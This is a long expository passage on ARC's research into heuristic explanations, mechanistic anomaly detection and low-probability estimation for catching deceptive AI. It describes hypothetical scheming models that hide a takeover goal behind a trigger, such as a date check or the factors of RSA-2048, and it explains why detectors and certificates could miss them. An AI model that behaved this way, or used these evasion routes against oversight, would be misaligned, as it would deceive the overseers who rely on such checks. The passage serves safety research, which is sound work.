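ARC doesn't require G to check π, because someone may have selected the network's parameters for being unlucky. For example, suppose a program has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs and a 1,000-bit setting θ, and each setting produces its own random list of 0s and 1s as outputs. For a typical setting, the average output is within about 0.0005 of 0.5. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, and the highest average among them is about 0.518. If someone selects the setting with that average, the average is high only because of the selection, and nothing in the setting's structure explains it.

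Sampling can detect this, because with 10,000 runs its typical error is 0.005, much less than the difference between 0.518 and 0.5. A mechanistic G that checks the same 10,000 inputs can't extrapolate from them to the other million, so its estimate stays very close to 0.5. An explaining algorithm with access to the selection process can correctly write in π that the average is unusually high, but G would have no quick way to confirm it.

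Verification would multiply G's allowed time by the length of θ, which is 1,000 in the example. Sampling uses 10,000 runs, so G could use 10 million, more than enough to check every input. For a network with billions of parameters, the factor would be in the billions.

ARC also argues that verification would be unnecessary if train and explain worked. A proof that E produces good explanations for a given type of network and training algorithm would already guarantee accurate estimates on average. The developer could then trust π because they had run E themselves.

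An outside party, such as a regulator, would not be in the same position. A certificate is valuable because a stranger can check it with little computation. If a company gave a regulator a network together with π, the regulator could run G, but G would not check whether the claims in π were true, so a dishonest company could edit π to hide a danger. The regulator could repeat the training run from the same seed and compare the results, but this would take at least as much computation as the original training. Otherwise it would have to observe the run or trust the company's records, so the assurance would come from supervising the process rather than from π itself.

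One of ARC's ideas would restore part of the check by making π a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the network's weights. G confirms that the reconstruction is correct, then makes its estimate as if π contained no further structure. An outsider could repeat the first step and be certain that π describes the right network. But the estimate is reliable only if no much shorter program could also reconstruct the weights quickly, and there is no general way to verify that efficiently. A hidden goal could be part of the structure that π leaves uncompressed.

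### Facts that come from outside the network

Even an honest explaining algorithm has to accept some learned facts without explanation, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks they may be the main reason ARC's project will fail. The algorithm can't also accept the model's good behavior without explanation.

The problem gets worse when a model uses outside tools. If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter, a full explanation of its success has to include why the interpreter works. If it searches the internet or talks to people, the explanation would have to cover those too. ARC's answer was that π needs to contain only as much information as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's aim of explaining the model's actual success rather than its beliefs about that success.

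One reader suggested replacing real data with realistic inputs that a second network generates from random numbers, which would turn every question about the first network into a purely mathematical one. Someone replied that this only moves the problem to the second network, which must itself have learned from real data and would also have to be explained.

In a separate exchange, Matolcsi asked an ARC researcher to name a worthwhile goal that would not depend on empirical regularities. After further thought, the researcher agreed that every realistic alignment application has to deal with such regularities, but still expected them to be easier to handle once ARC had a method for purely mathematical cases.

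ARC was earlier willing to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Matolcsi's worry applied directly to this, because an explanation that can assume the value of a queen might also assume that the model tells the truth. By 2026, ARC wanted to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the way the players choose their moves, so π has to account for it. Only facts about data from an unknown outside source, such as that a calculator gives correct answers, can remain unexplained, and ARC would learn these by ordinary machine learning.

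This makes the plan easier to test, since ARC couldn't attribute a failure to explain a chess program to the outside world. A successful explanation would predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. Nobody has yet produced such an explanation. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC adds that G would never output that a program "isn't trying". But if the program deliberately played badly in certain games, G's estimate of its chance of winning those games should fall.

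For real data, Winer distinguishes between the model and the world it learns from. Nobody can deduce how many users ask for homework help and how many want relationship advice, so those numbers have to come from sampling. Winer considers this safe because nothing has optimized the world to look good to us, unless someone plants misleading data. But gradient descent has optimized the model to look good, and possibly to deceive, so ARC doesn't want to rely on samples of the model's behavior.

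His simplest example combines the two approaches. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 but an unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples of the inputs and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically.

The gain can be large for rare outputs. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the model outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3, which happens about once in 740 times. With 1,000 samples, counting the 1s estimates this probability with a typical relative error of 86%. Estimating the mean first and then calculating the probability from the normal distribution reduces the typical error to about 10%.

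ARC has spent little time on real data, although Winer thinks the problem now consists of well-defined technical questions. The calculation above depends on knowing in advance that the inputs are normally distributed. Winer expects ARC to need similar assumptions for real inputs, and these are hard to test where they matter most. In the example, typically only one or two of the 1,000 samples would exceed 3, which is very little evidence about whether the normal distribution is accurate there.

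## A tampered camera and the detection of results with an unexplained cause

Estimates like these are averages over many inputs. ARC also hoped to use explanations to judge a single output, because a model can give a good-looking answer for a bad reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that looks right but doesn't come from the mechanism that explains the model's usual behavior. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

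### The diamond in the vault

Suppose a diamond lies in a vault full of cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show if people follow a given plan. People could choose the plan with the best predicted footage. The diamond stays in the vault under some plans, but under others a robber takes it and tampers with the cameras so that they still show a diamond. The predicted footage is the same in both cases, and if tampering is easier than guarding the diamond, a search for good footage may well find a plan that involves tampering.

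ARC starts from the fact that the footage is surprisingly consistent. Cameras at different angles show the same scene, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Something in the model's calculation must produce this consistency.

A simplified case with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, shows what an explanation has to account for. Suppose both sensors detect the diamond in 90% of the trusted cases, and neither does in the other 10%, when a thief has openly taken it. Under the presumption of independence, both would detect it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The explanation has to account for the other nine percentage points. The procedure then has four steps:

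1. People collect trusted data in which, as far as they know, nobody has tampered with a sensor.
2. A search finds an explanation π of why the model's predictions for the two sensors agree on these data. For example, π might show that one group of internal values determines both predictions. These values would represent whether the diamond is in place, but nobody has to recognize them as such.
3. The model receives a new plan and predicts that both sensors will detect the diamond.
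4. A checker tests whether π accounts for this prediction. If the internal values are in the state that normally produces good readings, the case passes. If the good readings come from somewhere else in the calculation, the checker raises a flag.

ARC thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and leave the normal explanation intact. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but the swap changes that arrangement. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not preserve the explanation, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't move them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that the robber engineered to leave no trace.

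Mark Xu of ARC compared mechanistic anomaly detection with quality control in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research. A factory can reject any product whose measurements are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead examines the reasoning that led to an output, so it can flag an ordinary input and let a strange one pass.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

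A real model may have many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe, and people can't be certain that their trusted data contain no tampering. If the data contained even a little tampering, the best explanation of the data would include it, and later tampering would count as normal.

ARC proposes checking whether a smaller part of the explanation would have been enough. People choose a number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering. A sub-explanation keeps only some of the mechanisms in π. It is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted data. For each new input, the checker looks for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the model's prediction. The checker passes the input if even this sub-explanation accounts for the prediction, and flags it otherwise.

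The following table applies this rule to four separate reasons, with invented frequencies.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | Flagged if ε = 0.1% | Flagged if ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 91% | no | no |
| A locked door stops the robber | 8.94% | no | yes |
| A decoy fools the robber | 0.05% | yes | yes |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | yes | yes |

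With ε at 0.1%, a sub-explanation can leave out tampering and still account for 99.99% of the trusted cases. It doesn't account for a new case of tampering, so the checker flags that case. No plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out the locked door. The checker also flags the harmless decoy because it is so rare.

ARC acknowledges that the method will produce some false alarms of this type. In its extreme example, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion. A sub-explanation could leave out any one of them, so the checker would flag every case. ARC thinks it can manage such errors, for example by choosing a smaller ε. If a sub-explanation could leave out individual cases instead of whole mechanisms, it could always leave out the new one, and the checker would flag every new case.

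### Harmless novelty

False alarms are a much more serious problem when conditions differ from those in the trusted data. If that data includes no attempts to rob the vault, it includes no defenses against robbers either. ARC concedes that the checker might flag a clever new defense as readily as it flags tampering.

Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi gives the example of a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defense and exclude tampering. He expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a somewhat unusual drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. But he wasn't sure this disagreement meant much, because ARC had no algorithm for either side to refer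 to.

Xu divides the problem in two. In the first part, new cases come from the same source as the trusted data, and he thinks the checker can flag everything it hasn't seen before. After a million trusted samples, he expects false alarms in about one case in a million, because anything much more common would already have appeared. This is right for any one mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can cause frequent false alarms. If there were a billion equally common mechanisms, a million samples would cover at most 0.1% of them, and the checker would flag nearly every new case.

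Filan raised a similar concern with the example of an AI journalist that must report on an attempted coup unlike anything in its training data. Xu replied that mechanisms should be more general than individual events. A model that has learned to add can use the same method on larger numbers than any in its training data. Likewise, an AI journalist that describes what its cameras show is still doing what it normally does, and the checker should flag it only if the journalist starts making things up.

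Filan then asked about an AI in the military command that has to respond to the coup. Such an AI faces a new type of problem, so its reasoning is "the same" as before only in a very general sense. In that sense, a model that had always been waiting for a chance to take over would also be doing the same thing when it acted. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

One of ARC's replies is that new situations matter less if the goal is to catch a deceptive model. The system could flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine. ARC has also proposed a variant that could accept new defenses without flagging them. When a reader pointed out that a new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason", Christiano (2022) answered in the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may stay healthy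 for a new one.

The variant makes this distinction by comparing two sensors. If a new defense works, the camera and the pressure plate both give good readings because the diamond is safe, as in the trusted data. If a robber tampers with them, each reading has its own cause. The checker therefore adds the condition that a sub-explanation must account for each reading separately on the new input while accounting for as little as possible of the agreement between them.

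With a new defense, a sub-explanation has to include how the defense keeps the diamond safe, or it couldn't account for the camera's reading. It also has to include how a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because this is needed to explain their agreement in the trusted data. The agreement is therefore explained, and the case passes. With tampering, a sub-explanation can include the effect on each sensor but leave out that one robber arranged both, since this was almost never why the sensors agreed in the trusted data. The agreement is then unexplained, and the checker flags the case.

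Matolcsi describes a later proposal in which a plan is suspicious if removing some of its actions makes the sensors disagree, because half-finished tampering is easy to notice. Removing half of the tampering may leave one camera showing the diamond while another doesn't. If the plan instead relies on an honest guard, removing half of the guard's actions may let the robber succeed, but then every camera shows an empty vault.

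Matolcsi sees several problems with this. An AI could hire someone to do the tampering, and without the hiring, the sensors would still agree. An honest AI could also look guilty if a robber attacked the cameras and the AI defended all of them. Without half of the AI's actions, the robber would gain control of only some cameras, and the sensors would disagree. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. He was also unsure what heuristic arguments contribute, because ARC had not worked out what it would mean to remove part of an explanation, such as the fact that gravity is constant.

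Because anomalies are so hard to define, ARC often worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation. A trusted slow model and an untrusted fast model learn the same task. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, and the checker has to detect this without running the slow model. This definition is precise, but Matolcsi doubted that it makes the problem easier. For example, the slow model could be a program that searches every possible continuation of a chess game, and the fast model could be a neural network that quickly chooses good moves. He couldn't imagine matching the network's internal values to steps of the search.

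### Deception throughout training

The second main objection is that deception could be part of the normal mechanism. Filan described a model that checks the date before every action. It behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model runs the same check throughout training and on the day it attacks.

Xu answered that the explanation of the model's good behavior in training would have to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the checker can raise a flag without knowing what the model is about to do. He acknowledged that this rule also flags harmless changes. A model trained before 2024 has never processed a request from 2024, so the date alone could trigger a flag.

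Christiano gave a similar answer to a reader who suggested that deceptive reasoning could influence everything a model does in training. Suppose the model always considers whether to tell the truth or betray its operators, and always chooses the truth in training. One can replace this deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for all the training behavior. A sub-explanation with the fixed answer is therefore plausibly good. It can't account for a later lie, so the checker would flag the lie.

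Matolcsi was not convinced that the necessary distinction exists. In his view, a scheming model that betrays its operators acts for its usual reason, which is to gain power in the long run, and it behaved well in training for the same reason. If people define "the usual reason" narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, they may get false alarms in every unfamiliar situation.

Christiano's answer is strongest when the model makes one decision that always comes out the same way in training. It is weaker if honesty results from many calculations that vary from case to case, because then there is no fixed answer to substitute. Matolcsi also points out that the model may already have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed. The method can allow for this only if ε is larger than the share of such cases, but a larger ε also makes the checker flag more harmless mechanisms. If the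 model secretly lied in 0.5% of the trusted cases, for example, ε would have to be above 0.5%, and the checker would then flag every harmless mechanism rarer than that.

### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

The plan also depends on the mathematical assumption that there is an efficient way to tell which mechanism led to a particular good reading. This might be false even if safety and tampering lead to good readings by different mechanisms. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this possibility with an example from number theory.

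The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n and passes n if

aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n.

Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560.

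In ARC's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to good sensor readings, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Someone who knew only this test and searched for a prime with some additional rare property might find a Carmichael number instead. A model could similarly predict good readings both when the diamond is safe and when there is tampering, without containing anything that distinguishes the two cases.

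The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish primes from numbers like 561. It looks for a number whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, only numbers that themselves leave remainder 1 or n − 1 have this property. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. In every case ARC knows of where two clearly different mechanisms lead to the same result, an efficient method can tell them apart.

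This is only weak evidence for the assumption. Without a definition of "different mechanisms", it is hard to recognize a counterexample. There is also no obvious way to derive a better test from the Fermat test automatically, and mathematicians didn't find a better test until the 1970s. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some precise version of the assumption is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

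A method for telling two mechanisms apart can also exist even if no one can find it. Christiano gives the example of an obfuscated program that outputs 1 if either of two conditions holds. Undoing the obfuscation would show which condition was true, but as with obfuscated backdoors, this is practically impossible from the finished code alone.

If the assumption is false, ARC expects other approaches to run into the same difficulty, including efforts to interpret a model's internal values. People would then need to rely on some other property of tampering. For example, they could install so many different sensors that deceiving all of them would be harder than guarding the diamond. ARC is wary of this because it would leave the most capable systems looking for ways to tamper, with only the defenses to stop them.

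### Detectors that use activations instead of explanations

Nobody can yet write a formal explanation of a large model, so researchers instead use its activations, the internal values it calculates for each input. They test whether the activations for a new input resemble those for trusted inputs.

The Mahalanobis distance is one standard measure of this resemblance. Suppose that two activations both have mean 0 and variance 1 in the trusted data, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance of a new pair (x, y) is

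(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

The pair (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, which is not unusual. The pair (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9, although each value on its own is just as common as in the first pair. A detector can therefore flag a break in the normal relation between the values, but it does not explain why the relation held or whether the output depended on it.

In 2022, ARC suggested several experiments. In one, researchers train a model with a backdoor and give the detector inputs with and without the trigger. ARC expected this to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger. It also suggested using ordinary language models. For instance, when a character in a story answers a question wrongly, a good detector should distinguish whether the model lacks the information to answer correctly or represents the character as ignorant or lying.

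The best-developed experiments use "quirky" language models, which EleutherAI, a research group, introduced in December 2023. The group trained models to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable, task-specific rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. The group reported strong results in telling the two behaviors apart without labeled examples of both.

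*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested a wide range of activation features and scoring rules on such models. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks. The paper concludes that these methods may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes ones probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

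Whether a detector is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If developers use it to clean up training data, they lose about 1% of their good examples, which is a small loss. Now suppose it monitors ten million outputs, of which 100 are dangerous. It flags 95 of these along with about 100,000 harmless ones, and misses five. If a single missed output can cause a catastrophe, the detector isn't good enough.

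The quirky models are also easier than the diamond example in one respect, because the prompt contains a different name in the anomalous cases. A deceptive model's inputs would not carry such a label, but here a detector could succeed by responding to the name rather than to the change in reasoning.

Benchmarks for measurement tampering are closer to ARC's example. Each case includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and the detector receives a limited set of trusted cases. It must find other cases in which the measurements look good but the outcome did not occur. One critic doubted that this would carry over to important real tasks, because people can't build sufficiently robust and redundant measurements for most of them.

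None of these experiments tests ARC's own proposal. A detector that fails might have worked with a real explanation, and a detector's success doesn't show that such explanations exist.

### No precise conjecture

In late 2022, ARC described three main challenges, one of which was to check whether a particular result is "because of" an explanation. ARC had some intuition for why this should be possible and expected significant progress within six months.

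One reader of Christiano's original post objected that the proposal was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would be a case where the model "knows" that the diamond is gone although the normal explanation still applies. But if the explanation applies, a defender can always reply that the model doesn't really know. Christiano disagreed, arguing that one could look for a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with sensors even though no heuristic argument distinguishes this from its normal behavior. ARC could also test the method on backdoors, but both tests still depend on ARC finding a formal definition of explanations.

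In June 2026, Michael Winer wrote in his overview for ARC that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He thought a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. But he couldn't say even roughly how such a method would work, and he didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic. He listed the idea as an optional part of ARC's plan and said work on it was mostly on hold while ARC tried to understand why models perform well.

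*Returning to ARC*, which Christiano published later that summer, did not change this. He still believes explanations will help train models according to the causes of what people observe, but ARC has spent little time on this application recently because it has to find explanations first.

In the discussion under that post, Christiano described an alternative that uses ordinary estimates. One would ask the estimator how likely it is that people would find something horribly wrong if they investigated, rather than whether a model's output has an unusual cause. This probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. The approach fails if the model could take over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing. One could instead ask what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most revealing moment. Christiano thinks answering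 such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, though he considers it far from foolproof. He writes that ARC would still have to work out at some point how to refer to the causes of observations and not only to the observations.

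## A model that misbehaves only on a rare signal, and whether an explanation could rule it out

Christiano suggests asking how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, which turns a question about causes into one about probability. But if a model misbehaves only on a rare signal, that probability may be far too small to measure by running the model. ARC calls the task of estimating such a small probability "low probability estimation".

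The task involves a model M, a probability distribution D over its inputs, and a catastrophe detector C, which is a program that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random input from D.

ARC also wants to use this number in training. One program would search for a distribution D that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, and training would change M to make them less likely on that distribution. This resembles adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model on them, but ARC's search would only have to find a suitable distribution, not a particular bad input.

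### Three conditions of one in a million each

In ARC's example of how deduction can beat sampling, an output is catastrophic only if three one-in-a-million conditions all hold. Deduction's advantage depends entirely on the conditions being independent, and the probability of a catastrophic output changes enormously if they aren't.

| How the conditions are related | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|
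| All three are independent | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Two always hold together, and the third is independent | 10⁻¹² |
| All three always hold together | 10⁻⁶ |

Each of the three rates is one in a million in every row, so measuring them separately can't show which row is true. Telling the rows apart requires knowing how the model produces its outputs. A scheming model could easily belong in the last row, because a single internal decision to defect might make all three conditions true at once.

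The relation can also lie in the inputs. In *Low Probability Estimation*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts and the three are independent, the chance of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. The model's weights need not contain any information about which is true, because that depends on the prompts people write.

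ARC again answers that the explanation needs to contain only as much information as the model does. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it makes the method much less useful for predicting everyday failures. A model probably contains no information about how often its users will trigger them.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. These models read text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token from a vocabulary of 48,262. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, Wu and Hilton used the event that the model's top prediction was one particular token, such as "tree".

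The inputs were eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words, with each token chosen independently. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. They selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would usually estimate the probability as 0.

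They compared two families of methods. The first is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. For example, suppose a model outputs "tree" only if two positions in the text each contain a particular token, and each of those tokens has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The true probability is one in a million. If one raises both chances to 1/2, a quarter of the inputs produce "tree". Each of these counts for (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004 instead of 1, and the average is

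0.25 × 0.000004 = 0.000001,

which is correct. One of the two importance sampling methods in the study changes the chances of each token separately. The other moves through the space of inputs by replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The second family, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The better of its two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the values just before the model's last step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing everything else. It then applies the presumption of independence to the two parts and combines every first part with every second part. n records give n² combinations, so 65,536 records would give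 about 4.3 billion. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

A small example shows both the advantage and the risk. Suppose the two parts in four records are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the model outputs the target token if they add up to more than 5. None of the four records reaches this total, but one of the 16 ways to pair a first part with a second part does (3 + 3), so QLD estimates the probability as 1/16. However, the parts are uncorrelated here without being independent. They might never be large at the same time, as in these four records, and then the true probability is 0.

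Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than QLD. QLD was more accurate than a simpler extrapolation that assumes a normal distribution, and that extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton treat the constant guess as equivalent to ordinary sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that changes each token separately did better on smaller models, and the one that searches for combinations did better on larger models. Results varied considerably between the eight kinds of text.

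Matolcsi, who admires the study, points out that it is a negative result for ARC's approach, since the method based on the presumption of independence lost to the baseline. *Low probability estimation in language models*, ARC's summary of the work, acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods exist and may have outperformed the two in the study, which would have widened the gap.

ARC is still more interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that produce the rare output, which is infeasible for a hash function such as SHA-256. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas QLD doesn't need an example of the bad behavior.

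### Newer results on the same models

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates of most methods with a formula whose constants they chose using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in a real application. They introduce a loss that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

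They also proposed GA-AMLS, a method that approaches the rare output in stages. It fits a distribution to the internal values just before the model's last step and draws points from it. It discards the points furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats this until the remaining points produce the token. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. For instance, six stages that each keep a tenth of the points would give an estimate of one in a million.

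When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method.

| Method | Main weakness on the rarest tokens |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Often finds no input that works, so the estimate is 0 |
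| QLD | Estimates are systematically too high |
| GA-AMLS | Less biased, but errors vary more between tokens and some estimates are far too low |

These results are more encouraging for methods that use internal values than the 2024 ranking was. But the smallest reference probabilities are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a typical error of 48% in the reference value. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some of the internal values their method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. They say the method estimates risk empirically and doesn't certify safety.

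All these experiments concern a single token after random text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful full-length answers, drawing samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model. This task is closer to real use, but the method still has to find examples of the harm.

QLD and GA-AMLS don't need such examples, but they extrapolate from values the model produced on ordinary inputs. If part of the model stays inactive on all those inputs, the recorded values may contain no trace of it. In that case, neither method would find a goal that becomes active only on a particular signal.

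### The year 2032 and the factors of RSA-2048

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that keeps checking whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until it concludes that 2032 has arrived. Testers could put later dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably detect inconsistencies, such as an implausible president.

Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers can't predict. Suppose the model checks three details and there are 1,000 plausible versions of each. Only one random set of articles in a billion would pass all three checks, so a tester with 65,536 runs would almost certainly miss the bad behavior. A good explanation could show that the model defects if three internal checks all succeed. An estimator could then use the explanation to calculate the probability of defection without finding the right articles,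 and training could remove the behavior.

A model could also wait for a signal that is much harder to include in a test. In an old example of Christiano's, which Matolcsi uses against low probability estimation, the model behaves well until an input contains the correct factors of RSA-2048. This published 617-digit number is the product of two very large primes that nobody has made public. Anyone given the factors could check them by multiplying, just as anyone can check that 83 × 97 is 8,051. But testers can't produce the factors. Matolcsi expects that people will eventually have enough computing power to find them, and the model would then attempt a coup.

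The factors have about 1,024 binary digits each. If a tester fills part of the input with a random number of that length, the chance that it is one of the two factors is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Hilton's method of randomizing details can therefore produce the signal, but with a probability so small that the method is hard to use.

### What a certificate would have to state

A certificate for this model might take the form

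Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ δ, for x drawn from D,

together with an explanation π that lets G calculate the probability. The limit δ means nothing unless the certificate also specifies the detector and the distribution.

If D resembles the text that users send today, it almost never includes the factors. The certificate could be entirely correct and the model could still defect as soon as someone published them. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input at least some probability. Such a distribution does say something about deployment, because

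harm in deployment ≤ K × harm on D,

where "harm" is the probability of a catastrophe and K is the largest factor by which any input is more likely in deployment than on D.

Suppose an input drawn from D contains the factors of RSA-2048 with probability 10⁻³⁰⁸, but after the factors are published, one deployment input in 1,000 contains them. Such inputs are then 10³⁰⁵ times as likely in deployment as under D, so K is at least 10³⁰⁵. To guarantee that the chance of harm in deployment is below one in a million, the estimate on D would have to be below 10⁻³¹¹. A model that always defects when it receives the factors would be expected to have an estimate of 10⁻³⁰⁸, so even an estimate that small would not rule out such a model.

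An estimator could in principle tell 10⁻³⁰⁸ from 10⁻³¹¹, since deduction can handle numbers of this size. The greater difficulty is that other kinds of failure are far more common. If random inputs cause an accidental catastrophe with probability 10⁻²⁰, the estimate is about 10⁻²⁰ with or without the hidden goal, which adds only one part in 10²⁸⁸. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

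Matolcsi objects to training on such estimates because a contribution of 10⁻³⁰⁸ would be "lost in the noise", so training to lower the estimate would be unlikely to change the model's plan. Lowering a number this small also gives a developer no evidence that the plan has disappeared.

### ARC's replies

According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the RSA problem and believes that solving it will take more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation, but he knows of no proposed solution.

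Hilton said in a 2025 talk that it might be possible to specify a distribution implicitly, for example as "all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros", even though nobody can produce such an input. One could similarly define D as the inputs that contain two primes whose product is RSA-2048. The signal would then have probability 1 instead of 10⁻³⁰⁸. An estimator wouldn't need the primes to deduce that the model's multiplication check would succeed, and it might then deduce what the model would do next.

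This would solve the problem for RSA-2048 if an estimator could reason about such a distribution in a language model, but no existing estimator can. Someone would also have to think of the condition first. A model could wait for the solution to any of many other puzzles, so the search would have to find the right distribution, perhaps by using the explanation to identify the check inside the model. Matolcsi doubts that such searches will succeed. He thinks it is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every input is realistic, and harder to predict that a model might misbehave on it without being able to name a bad input.

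ARC's more general reply is the same standard, that its estimates only have to be as good as the information the model has. Matolcsi says he spent a year trying to understand this standard and still can't explain one version of it, in which "what the model knows" means whatever training has built into its weights.

Matolcsi finds another version clearer. A scheming model that plans a coup must contain some estimate, explicit or not, of how likely its signal is to appear. It might predict that someone will factor RSA-2048 within decades, which would make its estimate hundreds of orders of magnitude higher than the testers' 10⁻³⁰⁸. Developers would very much like to extract that estimate. But Matolcsi argues that it is part of the model's reasoning on a particular occasion, so averaging over many inputs is the wrong way to find it. Extracting it would require eliciting the model's knowledge,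 which is the problem ARC started with.

### From an explanation to "no hidden goal"

An argument that uses an explanation to certify a model would need at least these premises:

1. Harm has a formal definition.
2. The model can't fool the catastrophe detector.
3. The input distribution covers everything the model will encounter in deployment.
4. The explanation is adequate, so it leaves out nothing that matters to the estimate.
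5. The estimate that G calculates from the explanation is accurate, and it is low enough.

If all five are true, the model is very unlikely to cause the defined harm in deployment.

**A formal definition of harm.** Wu and Hilton show that formal definitions can cover more than one might expect. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 ending its answer with "YES" when asked whether the code has bugs. This is precise enough for an estimator, but it describes GPT-4's verdict rather than the bug itself. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, one reader argued that alignment depends on what people meant and on what happens in the world, so no analysis of a model's computation can recover it. The reader still thought explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system carries out an irreversible action without confirmation.

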